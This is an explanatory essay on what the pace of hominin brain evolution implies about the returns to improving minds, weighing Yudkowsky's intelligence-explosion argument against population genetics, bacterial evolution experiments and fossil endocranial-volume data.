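# What the pace of human brain evolution says about the returns to improving minds

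## The argument and the assumptions it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that are good at designing machines build even better designers, which do the same in turn, until the machines far exceed any human mind. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

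Many people have since questioned this argument. A machine can be a better designer than its makers without setting off an intelligence explosion. Suppose it finds a way to make itself 10% more capable, the improved version finds only a further 1%, and the version after that 0.1%. If this pattern continues, the improvements never stop, but the total never exceeds about 11%. An explosion requires gains in intelligence to keep producing further gains without fading, much as reinvested interest earns more interest.

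In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, posed the open problem of whether the returns to improving minds would fade. He explained it using k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. If k is below one, the reaction dies away, and the equivalent for AI is an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above one, the result is steady compound growth, of the kind the world economy has had for decades. An explosion needs k well above one and a short delay between rounds. The case for a fizzle is that many problems in computer science require multiplying the computing power for each equal step in performance. If making a mind smarter is like that, an AI improving itself will soon be putting enormous effort into tiny improvements.

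Yudkowsky noted that every AI of 2013 stalled without outside help, so there were no self-improving machines to study. But natural selection had already greatly improved one general intelligence, from something like a chimpanzee's to a human's. Yudkowsky thought this record was evidence against the fizzle, which would look likely if each improvement had required far more selection than the one before.

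### Two steps in the fossil record

Hominins ("hominids" in older texts, including Yudkowsky's) are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Genetic evidence places the split between six and nine million years ago, according to the Natural History Museum in London. Yudkowsky's argument uses three later markers: *Australopithecus*, a group of small-brained apes that walked upright; *Homo erectus*, the first hominin with roughly human body proportions; and *Homo sapiens*.

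The table below uses the best-known species of *Australopithecus*, *Australopithecus afarensis*, with dates from the Natural History Museum's *Australopithecus afarensis Lucy species*. The dates for the middle marker come from the museum's *Homo erectus our ancient ancestor*. Because brains do not fossilise, the table uses endocranial volume, the volume inside the skull in cubic centimetres, as a proxy for brain size. These volumes are averages from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023).

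| Group | When it lived | Mean endocranial volume (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 | – |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.7 to 3 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus*, early African | from about 2 million years ago | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | until at least 250,000 years ago | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | from about 300,000 years ago | 1,499 | 29 |
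| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | over 500 |

Tattersall and colleagues treat the early African skulls as a separate species, *Homo ergaster*, while the Natural History Museum follows the more common practice and counts them as *Homo erectus*. The classification matters here because the choice of skulls for the midpoint determines which step is larger. With the African skulls as the midpoint, the first step added 379 cm³ and the second, up to living people, added 505 cm³. With the Asian skulls, the first step added 513 cm³ and the second 371 cm³. The Asian skulls are mostly younger, so using them also lengthens the first interval and shortens the second. Comparing two steps is about the crudest test of a trend, and a better test needs the full fossil curve.

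### The simple argument

An early version appears in a blog post that Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008, during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Constant selection pressure on the hominin line, the post argues, had improved brains at a pace that was "roughly, linear or accelerating". The 2013 paper puts the same thought as a comparison of intervals. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

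1. Natural selection acted on hominin brains with roughly constant strength.
2. Cognitive ability did not improve more slowly as time went on.
3. So a given amount of selection kept producing at least as much improvement as before. The returns on selection did not diminish.
4. So an AI's returns on improving itself need not diminish either.

The dates support the basic comparison of intervals. Between 1 and 1.7 million years passed from *Australopithecus afarensis* to the first *Homo erectus*, and about 1.7 million from then to the oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*. The second step therefore took 1 to 1.7 times as long as the first, far less than ten times as long. It does not look any faster, though. Yudkowsky's own illustration used intervals of 3.2 and then 1.8 million years, which suggest a speedup that these dates do not support.

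Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 by arithmetic if "cognitive ability" means the same thing throughout. This has to be assumed, because intelligence can't be tested directly in fossils and must be inferred from skull volume, stone tools, traces of fire and the shape of the throat (for speech). The argument also assumes that the gain in line 2 came from selection. If people at the end of the record did cleverer things because they had learned more from one another, some of that gain was not a return on selection.

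Line 4 assumes much more, because it treats the difficulty that natural selection faced as a guide to the difficulty that an engineer, or an AI redesigning itself, would face. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that selection is the weaker designer. It has no foresight and can only keep small changes that help immediately, which is why it almost never produces a freely rotating wheel, a part any engineer can design. On this view, where selection found a workable solution, deliberate design should find one at least as good. But even if every step is easier for engineers, their progress could follow a different curve. They could find the steps up to *Homo erectus* vastly easier than evolution did and the later steps only slightly easier, and then their progress would slow where evolution's had not. Yudkowsky grants that this is possible but thinks it improbable, since nothing in the evidence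 suggests that particular irregularity.

Yudkowsky also draws a stronger conclusion than the one in line 4. He argues that if a steady outside pressure could improve minds at a steady rate, then minds that get better at improving themselves "ought to go FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway. This argument adds a model of reinvestment to the evolutionary evidence, and someone could accept lines 1 to 4 but reject that model.

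### What it means for returns to diminish

Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait affect the number of surviving offspring. Selection for cleverness is weak if slightly cleverer parents raise slightly more children, and strong if they raise many more. Pressure adds up over generations, so we can speak loosely of the total selection a lineage has undergone. The returns on selection are the cognitive gain from each added unit of selection.

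Suppose the first unit of selection adds 100 points on an invented scale of cognitive ability. Under constant returns, the second and third units add 100 each. Under diminishing returns they might add 50 and then 25, and under increasing returns 150 and then 225. We could easily tell these cases apart if we could count units of selection, but fossils can be dated without showing how much selection occurred. If the record showed a gain of 100 points in each of three successive million-year periods, returns would be constant if selection ran at one unit per period. The same fossils would also fit diminishing returns if selection ran at one unit, then two, then four, because the gain per unit would then be 100, 50 and 25.

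A single identity covers all such cases:

**gain per year = selection per year × gain per unit of selection**

The chain rule of calculus gives d*C*/d*t* = d*S*/d*t* × d*C*/d*S*, where *C* is cognitive ability, *S* is accumulated selection and *t* is time. This is true by definition, just as a car's speed equals the fuel it burns per hour times the distance it covers per litre. If a car holds a steady 80 kilometres an hour while burning more fuel each hour than the last, its mileage is getting worse.

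The fossil and archaeological records provide evidence about the left-hand side, while line 3 of the argument is about the last term, the returns. Inferring the returns from the records requires knowing or assuming the middle term, selection, and the simple argument assumes it was constant. The inference is very sensitive to that assumption, because each doubling of selection that goes unnoticed makes the inferred returns too high by another factor of two.

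The steepness of the decline also matters. "Diminishing" can mean anything from losing a few percent per step to needing ten times as much effort for each further equal gain, and only a steep decline makes a fizzle look likely. If selection was constant, two roughly equal steps in roughly equal times rule out a tenfold rise in effort, but the comparison is too coarse to detect a mild decline.

### The careful version

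Yudkowsky calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote that points to a later section of the paper, where he abandons line 1. Selection could not increase without limit, but it could shift from other traits onto the brain, and he holds that in hominins this "almost certainly" happened. Humans are much more likely to compete over who has the better brain than over armour, as scorpions may, and this became truer as hominins did more with their brains. In *New report*, the forum post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky likewise described the pressures as "probably increasing". To show how large this concession might be, he imagines a thousand times as much selection on brains in the 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus*. If the pace of improvement had only doubled over that time, the identity would put the return on each unit of selection at one five-hundredth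 of its old value.

The human brain looks much like a chimpanzee's scaled up, with a larger prefrontal cortex (the region behind the forehead). A thousandfold increase in the strength of selection, sustained for millions of years, might have produced a new and far more complex organ, but Yudkowsky does not think the lack of one is evidence against intense selection. Complex machinery has to evolve in sequence, because a mutation that helps only in the presence of another does not spread until the other is common. Stronger selection can speed up each stage and let more independent improvements evolve at the same time, but the stages must still happen in order, and a few hundred thousand generations are not many for evolving new organs. So the anatomy leaves the middle term of the identity about as uncertain as before.

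Rising selection can explain any acceleration in the record, even if each unit of selection produced the same amount of improvement throughout. Yudkowsky therefore does not claim in the paper that returns increased. His 2008 post had instead attributed any acceleration to existing adaptations opening up more possibilities for further ones. In terms of the identity, he moved the source of the acceleration from the last term to the middle one.

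Yudkowsky's main argument against concluding that returns fell comes from population genetics. A mutation that brings only a tiny advantage will probably vanish by chance before it spreads, and if it does spread, it will take a very long time. If the advantage from each new brain mutation had shrunk drastically, hominin brains would have more or less stopped evolving, but they did not. So a lot of selection should come with a lot of cognitive improvement. The paper concludes that there is "not much room" for reading decreasing returns into the evolutionary record, which is a weaker claim than line 3.

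However, this floor is under fitness, meaning surviving offspring, while the argument needs a floor under cognition. Fitness returns are the extra offspring that a given gain in cognition or brain size brings, and they depend on circumstances as well as intelligence. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people who ever lived, who had one child. If small cognitive gains came to bring disproportionately many more offspring, mutations could keep spreading even as each added less and less to intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility and gives the example of runaway sexual selection, in which everyone wants the mate who seems even slightly the smartest, but he considers it a strained reading of the evidence.

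It may be less strained than he allows. Selection on a trait can strengthen because individuals come to vary more in it, in which case the floor holds. It can also strengthen because the same difference in intelligence comes to matter more for survival and mating. His concession that selection rose would then be a reason to expect that smaller cognitive steps were enough, without anything as exotic as runaway mate choice. The room for diminishing returns therefore depends on why selection rose as well as by how much.

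Yudkowsky also argues from the absence of rivals. If each advance in cognition had been much harder to evolve than the last, the leading species should have slowed down and others should have caught up. Chimpanzees, for instance, would have had time to evolve a simple protolanguage (words without grammar) while hominins were still evolving full syntax. Poison follows this pattern, since millions of species are poisonous and none dominates. Only one species has human-level cognition, so Yudkowsky concludes that the difficulty of advancing cannot have risen steeply. But the comparison assumes that other species were under comparable selection for intelligence. If that selection intensified in hominins and not in chimpanzees, as the careful version of the argument supposes, a wide gap would open up even under diminishing returns.

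Apart from the dispute over how strong selection was, there are three main replies to the inference from evolution to AI. The first is that much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from language and accumulated culture, a threshold that hominins may have crossed only once, so the lead is a poor measure of what better brains yield. The second is that the body limits brain size, because the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy and has to fit through the birth canal. Brains may therefore have grown when those limits loosened and stopped when they tightened, whatever the returns on intelligence were. The third is that natural selection did not get better at improving brains as brains improved. Even if the record of brain growth were a perfectly straight line, it would describe a process without the feedback loop that Good's intelligence explosion depends on.

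## What population genetics implies about returns

Yudkowsky's claim that the returns on selection cannot have collapsed draws on an old result about how chance affects the spread of new mutations. A new mutation begins as a single copy in one individual. Even if it is useful, its carrier may die young or happen not to pass it on, and most useful mutations vanish this way within a few generations. The few that survive this period can go on to fixation, when every member of the population carries them. Geneticists measure a mutation's usefulness by its fitness advantage, *s*; if *s* = 3%, carriers leave 3% more surviving offspring than the population average.

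### Why mutations of tiny benefit rarely spread

The chance of fixation is about 2*s*, so a mutation with a 3% advantage disappears 94 times out of 100. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked this out in 1927, and *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (Kimura 1962) derives it from a more general formula. To see where the 2 comes from, suppose each copy of the mutation leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, 1 + *s* on average, and call π the chance that its line never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring copies do. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard assumption, then 1 − π = e^(−(1 + *s*)π), which gives π ≈ 2*s* when *s* is small.

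The rule assumes that luck in reproduction is spread fairly evenly. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* generalizes it to 2*s* divided by the variance in offspring number. That variance is about 1 in the standard model. If a few individuals produce most of the young and the variance is 4, the 6% chance falls to 1.5%.

How fast a mutation spreads also depends on *s*. While a successful mutation is rare, its numbers grow by a factor of about 1 + *s* each generation, so in a population of *N* it takes roughly ln(*N*)/*s* generations to become common. Replacing the remaining copies of the old version takes about as long again, for a total of roughly 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. Yudkowsky's example is a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000. The table adds two weaker mutations and converts generations to years at 25 years per generation.

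| Advantage *s* | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

A more exact formula in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* shortens the first two times to about 730 and 5,700 generations, which doesn't change the argument.

By the simple formula, the mutation in the bottom row would take longer to spread than the 1.7 million years between the first *Homo erectus* and the oldest known *Homo sapiens*. This is what Yudkowsky means by a floor. He writes that if the benefit of each step towards some adaptation shrinks a thousandfold, the adaptation does not evolve at all, rather than just taking longer. He applies this to reports that human genetic change had sped up a hundredfold since farming began, and argues that even that much extra change would not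 allow the returns on each mutation to have fallen significantly.

The time available sets only a low floor on the benefit of each mutation, though. A mutation with a 0.3% fitness benefit can spread in 220,000 years, so the benefit of each new brain mutation could have dropped tenfold after *Homo erectus* and the later mutations would still have had time to reach fixation. The pace of evolution gives a better argument. The fitness that a population gains per generation from new mutations is the number of useful mutations that arise, times the chance that each one spreads (2*s*), times the fitness benefit of each (*s*). The pace is therefore proportional to the square of *s*, and a tenfold drop in benefit slows progress a hundredfold. The two intervals in the previous section show nothing close to a hundredfold slowdown. If useful mutations kept arising at the same rate, and if evolution worked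 by fixing them one at a time, this rules out a tenfold drop in their fitness benefit.

### Mutation supply and waiting in sequence

Useful mutations need not have kept arising at the same rate. A population of *N* people carries 2*N* copies of the genome, and each copy can mutate, so any given improvement arises sooner in a larger population. *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* (Hayward and Sella, 2022) uses a human mutation rate of about 1.25 in 100 million per DNA letter per generation. At that rate, a given letter mutates about once every 80 generations in a population of 500,000. Each letter can change into any of three others, so a particular change occurs about once every 240 generations. Since only 6% of such mutations succeed at *s* = 3%, the wait for a successful one is about 4,000 generations, or 100,000 years. In a population of 10,000, a common rough estimate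 for the breeding population of early humans, the wait is 5 million years.

The mutation is equally good for the brain in both cases, though the larger population acquires it fifty times sooner. A hominin lineage whose numbers grew would therefore have improved faster. This would look like rising returns on selection, but it wouldn't be evidence about how hard minds are to improve. Population growth could also have hidden a real decline in returns, because by the arithmetic above, a hundredfold larger supply of useful mutations makes up for a tenfold drop in the benefit of each.

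Mutations that depend on one another cause a different delay because they have to spread in sequence. A spreads first, then B, which needs A, then C, which needs both. A may later change into a form that relies on B and C, so that the system fails if any part is missing. About 78 such stages fit between the first *Homo erectus* and the oldest *Homo sapiens* if each takes 875 generations, and about eight fit if each takes 8,750. These counts are rough, since B can start to spread before everybody has A.

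Yudkowsky used this waiting to explain why intense selection left no strikingly new organ in the human brain. It also helps his case about returns. Selecting on more mutations in parallel does not shorten a chain in which each mutation depends on the one before, so extra selection produces smaller and smaller gains in complex machinery. These diminishing returns come from the way sexual populations evolve. A designer who can hold the whole mechanism in mind and change A, B and C at once would not face them.

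### Why cheaper thinking might lead to bigger brains

Yudkowsky's other theoretical argument concerns how the body divides its energy. Selection favours spending energy on the brain, the immune system or anything else only to the extent that it leads to more surviving offspring. If a little extra energy led to more surviving offspring when spent on immunity than on thinking, selection would shift energy towards immunity until a little more would help equally in either place. Now suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring so that it can do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. Would selection then make the brain smaller or larger?

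A brain that becomes more efficient should shrink if more thinking is worth little. Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting after switching to efficient bulbs, and a hominin that can already outwit any deer gains little from getting better at it. The brain should also shrink if more thinking is hard to get because one part of the brain scales badly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals that each need a bun and a hot dog. Every bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. If buns take no work, the cook saves nine units, but a tenth hot dog takes ten, so 54 units still won't make a tenth meal.

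Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominin brains that extra thinking kept increasing the number of offspring and that extra brain tissue kept improving thought. Economists know this pattern as the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use can raise total spending on it. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. When Yudkowsky announced the paper, he gave this argument as an example of what readers would not have heard before, and he warned against treating the growth of brains as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size.

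We can use a small model to work out how fast returns would have to diminish before brains stopped growing. Let *m* be brain size, *a* the efficiency of the wiring and *c* the fitness lost per unit of brain, so that the brain does *am* units of thinking and reduces fitness by *cm*. Selection moves *m* towards the size at which the fitness gained from thinking minus the fitness lost is greatest.

- If the benefit is the logarithm of thinking, so that each doubling of thinking adds the same amount, the best size is *m* = 1/*c*. Efficiency has dropped out, and better wiring leaves brain size where it was.
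- If the benefit is the square root of thinking, the best size is *m* = *a*/(4*c*²). Brain size then grows in step with efficiency.

Logarithmic returns are therefore the borderline. This substantially supports Yudkowsky's position, because the case for an intelligence fizzle assumes logarithmic returns. But square-root returns also diminish steeply, since doubling the benefit takes four times as much thinking, and we can't use growth in brain size to distinguish them from constant or increasing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that the argument yields "very little quantitatively".

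The model also shows that the argument depends on better wiring having caused brains to grow. Suppose returns are logarithmic and wiring never improves, but each doubling of thinking comes to be worth three times as many offspring, perhaps because rivals have become cleverer. The best brain size then triples. It triples again if the burden of running brain tissue falls by two-thirds, which better food might achieve. So brains could have grown under the logarithmic returns that the argument is supposed to exclude. Yudkowsky thinks better wiring was the cause, because organ size can change quickly under strong selection. He argues that evolution would have produced humans much sooner if all it had to do was scale up an *Australopithecus* brain.

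One reader of Yudkowsky's announcement objected that the reasoning was circular, because the only measure of past fitness returns is the brain sizes they are meant to explain. The objection is right about measurement, but the argument can still be tested because it should work in both directions. The mean endocranial volume of living people is 11% below that of Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. If brain growth is evidence that returns held up, this shrinkage should be evidence that they fell. Yudkowsky accepts this. He finds it plausible that the fitness returns to further cognition levelled off in very recent history, and notes that people could still have become cleverer while their brains shrank.

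Yudkowsky also raises a more optimistic possibility, that each improvement to the brain could have raised the value of the next. A $1,000,000 innovation that improves every process by 1% is a bad purchase for a company worth $10,000,000 but a good one for a company worth $1,000,000,000. Better wiring and a bigger brain likewise make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky sees no good way to estimate how strong this effect was.

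### How a small cognitive gain can win a large prize

Both arguments are about offspring rather than cognition. A mutation's fitness advantage is the cognitive gain it brings multiplied by the number of extra offspring per unit of cognition, so drawing conclusions about cognition requires an estimate of that number.

An early mutation might add one point on an invented scale of cognitive ability, when a point is worth 3% more offspring. A much later mutation might add a tenth of a point, when a point is worth 30%. Both have *s* = 3%, so both have a 6% chance of fixation and take 875 generations to fix in a population of 500,000. The cognitive return per mutation has fallen by 90%, but the floor on fitness returns doesn't rule out this decline, because the fitness return hasn't changed.

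An exchange rate can rise like this whenever rewards go to whoever comes first. If the cleverest member of a group wins most of the mates or arguments, being slightly cleverer than the runner-up may be worth as much as being far cleverer. Runaway sexual selection is a case of this kind. Yudkowsky concedes that, to whatever extent it happened, we should lower our estimate of how much of the benefit would carry over to a machine trying to work out how proteins fold, since being slightly better at that brings no outsized reward.

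Conversely, once a hunter can outwit any deer, a large cognitive gain may bring almost no extra offspring. Selection would then do little to spread improvements that an engineer would value. Population genetics can't settle which distortion was larger, because that depends on what hominins were competing over.

### Evolution without sweeping mutations

The calculations so far cover one new mutation at a time, which poorly describes how most bodily and mental traits evolve. The number of genetic variants that affect a human trait ranges from a few thousand for the simple measurements in a standard blood test to more than 100,000 for height, according to *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response* (Milligan, Hayward and Sella, 2025). Geneticists call such traits polygenic. Most of these variants are already present in the population, with different people carrying different versions,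 and selection can change a trait's average by making thousands of them slightly more or less common.

Very small changes in the frequencies of many variants can shift a trait's average substantially. In a simple example, 10,000 independently inherited variants of equal effect control a trait, and each has a frequency of 50%. Raising every frequency to 51% would increase the trait's average by 2.8 of its original genetic standard deviations, putting the new average above more than 99% of the old population. No variant would be near fixation, and the change at any single one would be hard to detect.

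Hayward and Sella modelled a trait that has a best value, with fitness falling on either side. If the environment changes and the best value moves, the population average follows at a rate equal to the product of the remaining distance, the heritable variation in the trait and the strength of selection on it. In their simulations, the average nearly catches up within a few hundred generations. A much slower phase follows, lasting on the order of 2*N* generations, in which some variants become fixed by chance and others are lost. Variants that move the trait in the favoured direction fix slightly more often because they are slightly more common when this phase begins.

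Even tiny advantages matter in this process. Kimura's general formula covers mutations that are already common. For very weak selection, it reduces to a result he credits to Alan Robertson, that the total expected advance is 2*N* times the change in the first generation. For example, suppose a variant at 50% frequency in a population of 10,000 has an advantage of one part in 100,000, thirty times smaller than in the bottom row of the table. Its chance of fixation is 55%, compared with 50% for a variant with no advantage. The difference is trivial for one variant, but across all 10,000 variants in the example above it would eventually raise the trait by about 14 of its original standard deviations, if the advantages stayed constant and the variants were still inherited independently.

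So single mutations need no minimum benefit when a trait is polygenic, as brain size very likely is. But the average of such a trait rises only while individuals with higher values have more offspring, so hominin brains could not have kept growing for millions of years unless larger-brained individuals had more offspring for much of that time. This preserves a good part of Yudkowsky's conclusion about fitness.

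Fast adaptation also makes the pace of brain growth harder to interpret. If a population needs only a few hundred generations to catch up with a new optimal brain size, then over a million years the pace of growth mostly reflects how fast the optimum moved. Food, climate, rivals and the quality of the existing wiring could all have moved it. The difficulty of finding improvements would hardly show in the record unless heritable variation ran short.

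The evidence that human adaptation worked this way is mostly indirect. Hayward and Sella cite analyses in which the rival pattern, a new mutation of large effect sweeping through the whole population, was rare over roughly the last 500,000 years, although people clearly adapted to a great deal in that time. Milligan and colleagues note that direct evidence for polygenic adaptation is still lacking. Researchers look for such evidence by adding up tiny frequency changes across all the variants linked to a trait, and small errors in how they account for ancestry can produce a false signal. Single mutations of large effect do sometimes matter, as with the ability to digest milk in adulthood.

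Some changes in hominin brain size may not have been adaptations. Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, stress that processes other than selection, including random shifts in gene frequency, have been important causes of the evolution of bodily traits. Because random shifts don't favor any direction, they are a bad explanation for a threefold increase in brain size, but they could account for some of the smaller differences between hominin species.

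### What bacteria do under constant selection

Unlike hominins, bacteria have evolved for tens of thousands of generations in an environment that researchers held constant. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor. Every day the researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later thaw ancestors and compete them against their descendants. Fitness here means a population's growth rate relative to its competitor's.

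The early gains were large and the later ones small. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested a formula that the group had fitted to the first 50,000 generations:

**fitness = (0.00515 × generations + 1)^0.095**

This formula puts the rise in fitness at 46% over the first 10,000 generations and less than 2% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. Later in the experiment, fitness rises by about 7% each time the number of elapsed generations doubles, so each further 7% gain takes twice as many generations as the one before. The formula sets no upper limit on fitness. Nine of the populations, measured in more than 1,100 new competitions, improved by an average of 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 3.9% from this formula and 1.3% from a rival formula with an upper limit.

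Yudkowsky argues that a lot of selection can't coexist with strongly diminishing returns per mutation, because "we wouldn't get much evolution, period". The bacteria show that the two can coexist for a very long time. But their gains also slowed conspicuously under roughly constant selection, which supports him. A hominin line with the same returns and the same steady selection should have slowed dramatically between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If returns diminished that steeply and the line still took two roughly equal steps in roughly equal times, something else must have risen to compensate, such as selection on brains, the supply of mutations or the rewards for being clever.

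A large part of the slowdown comes from the way mutations interact, which geneticists call epistasis. In diminishing-returns epistasis, a beneficial mutation helps a well-adapted strain less than a poorly adapted one, and the benefit often falls linearly as the strain's initial fitness rises. *Epistasis and evolution* reviews the evidence that bacteria, yeast and viruses that infect bacteria adapt more slowly the fitter they already are, and gives this kind of epistasis as a potential explanation.

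One cause is a bottleneck, in which a better enzyme stops helping once another enzyme further along the same pathway limits the output. *Epistasis* describes simulations of *E. coli* metabolism in which growth levelled off as improvements accumulated. Bottlenecks may not fully explain the pattern, because harmful mutations also do more damage in fitter strains, as *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* points out. If brains work the same way, Yudkowsky is too hopeful in thinking that wiring and size raise each other's value. However, these experiments measured how fast microbes grow, and no comparable measurements exist for mutations that affect thinking.

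The slowdown also depends on the environment, and a new environment can make large, easy improvements available again. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* reports that when nitrogen rather than carbon was the scarce nutrient, the bacteria gained 56% in fitness in 1,000 generations. The long-term populations had taken at least 20,000 generations to improve that much. Over the same 1,000 generations, bacteria that evolved in the long-term experiment's own carbon-limited medium showed no significant gain.

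Hominins kept meeting new problems as they moved into new habitats, ate new foods and dealt with cleverer rivals. Their brains could therefore have grown at a steady pace over a long period even if the returns to better brains diminished sharply on each problem.

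## How fast brains grew in the fossil record

A comparison of three species can't show whether brains grew between them steadily, in a sudden jump, or in a burst after a long pause. To find out, several teams have collected measurements of hundreds of skulls and fitted statistical models to the whole series. They agree that brain size roughly tripled in three million years, but disagree about whether it grew gradually, whether it grew within species, and whether the growth sped up.

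### Steady growth or bursts

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich 2022) merges data from 14 earlier studies, taking the median where they gave different volumes or ages for the same skull. The merged series has 233 specimens with 98 different ages, the oldest about 3.2 million years. To follow the broad lineage that led to living people, Gingerich left out children's skulls and *Paranthropus*, a side branch of hominins with massive teeth and small brains.

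To tell a trend from noise, Gingerich examined how the difference in brain size between two ages depended on the time separating them, across almost every possible pair of ages, 4,747 in all. If brains grow steadily, doubling the time between skulls doubles the difference in their brain size. If brain size wanders at random, the typical difference grows with the square root of the time, so it takes four times as long to double. If brain size hovers around a fixed value, which biologists call stasis, the typical difference does not grow with time.

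The age of a typical fossil is uncertain by about 100,000 years. Gingerich therefore averaged the skulls within bins of that width, smoothed the averages slightly, and applied the test to every stretch of at least five bins. Four phases stood out from random change:

- 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago: stasis
- 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago: growth
- 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago: stasis
- 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago: growth

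On this reading, brains grew for only about 1.2 million of the 3.2 million years, but the boundaries between growth and stasis are blurred. Some stretches that begin as early as 2.3 million years ago count as growth, and some that end as late as 1.7 million years ago count as stasis.

The phases also depend on the width of the bins. Without bins, stasis dominates the series. With bins of 50,000 years, the two growth phases look no different from random wandering. With bins of 200,000 years, the growth phases are clear and the plateaus look random. A single straight line through all the skulls makes the entire period look like steady growth. Most of these analyses put turning points near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago, so the turning points are more trustworthy than the label on any one phase.

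Individual variation explains much of this sensitivity. In living people the standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average, while Gingerich's long-run trend is a rise of about 4% per 100,000 years. If early hominins varied as much as we do, the older of two skulls 100,000 years apart would be larger almost four times in ten. With skulls a million years apart, this would happen in about one pair in 600. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. A weak but persistent trend should look like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones, so the dependence on time scale is not evidence against it.

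Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, came to a different conclusion from mostly the same fossils. They grouped skulls from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago into 200,000-year bins and compared six models of brain size over time. Three of the models were a steady trend, a random walk and stasis. In the other three, stasis gave way to a new level of stasis, a random walk or a trend. The steady trend fit best by a wide margin and accounted for 68% of the variation in the bin averages.

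This is weaker evidence against bursts than it appears. None of the six models allowed brains to alternate between pausing and growing, so the comparison could not have detected Gingerich's pattern even if it was correct. The bins were also twice as wide, which favours a smooth trend. Du and colleagues themselves suspect that the gradual trend consists of shorter episodes of growth, stasis and random drift that the fossils are too sparse to resolve.

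Even with pauses, such a long trend is unusual. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 fossil sequences, each following one trait through time in one of 53 lineages. A directional trend best described only 5% of the sequences, or 13% with more sensitive methods. Most traits that palaeontologists have followed either fluctuate around a stable value or drift in no consistent direction, but hominin brain size did neither for long enough to cancel its growth.

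### Growth within species and replacement of species

The average brain size of all hominins can rise without any species evolving a larger brain, because small-brained species can die out. If one species averages 500 cm³ and another 900 cm³, the average of the two is 700 cm³. If the smaller-brained species goes extinct, the average rises to 900 cm³. A trend caused by such extinctions would provide little evidence about how hard it is to improve a brain.

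Du and colleagues measured how much of the trend arose this way. For each 300,000-year interval, they split the change in average volume into growth within surviving lineages, the appearance of new lineages, and the disappearance of old ones. Growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the total when they sorted the fossils into fewer species and 64% when they sorted them into more. Replacement mattered most when larger-brained *Homo* appeared about 2 million years ago and when the East African *Paranthropus* vanished about 1.4 million years ago.

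Tattersall and colleagues reject the gradual picture and argue that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species. Their strongest evidence comes from East Africa. Three skulls from around 1.6 to 1.5 million years ago have braincase volumes of 848, 804 and 900 cm³. A skull from 1.4 to 1.2 million years ago reaches 1,067 cm³, two from about a million years ago have 995 cm³ each, and one from 900,000 years ago has only 700 to 800 cm³. If all of these belonged to one species, its brain size hardly changed in 800,000 years. Then *Homo heidelbergensis*, found in both Africa and Europe, appeared by about 600,000 years ago with an average of 1,227 cm³.

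The skulls of *Homo erectus* from Java follow a different course:

| Site in Java | Approximate age (years) | Volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Sangiran | 1.3 to 1.0 million | 917 |
| Trinil | 800,000 | 940 |
| Sambungmacan | 500,000 | 986 |
| Ngandong | 110,000 | 1,148 |

This looks like steady growth within a species. But Tattersall and colleagues think the Ngandong people may have been a separate species, in which case the largest step is a jump between species. Palaeontologists often have to assign fossils to species from the shape of a few damaged bones, so whether the same skulls show growth within a species or a new species with a larger brain can depend on how they classify them.

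Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew separately in Asia, Europe and Africa. In Europe, this happened in the line that led to the Neanderthals. A large group of skulls from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, about 450,000 years old, averages 1,233 cm³, and the later Neanderthals average 1,415 cm³. Because brains grew separately in three regions, a single lucky mutation is a poor explanation for the trend.

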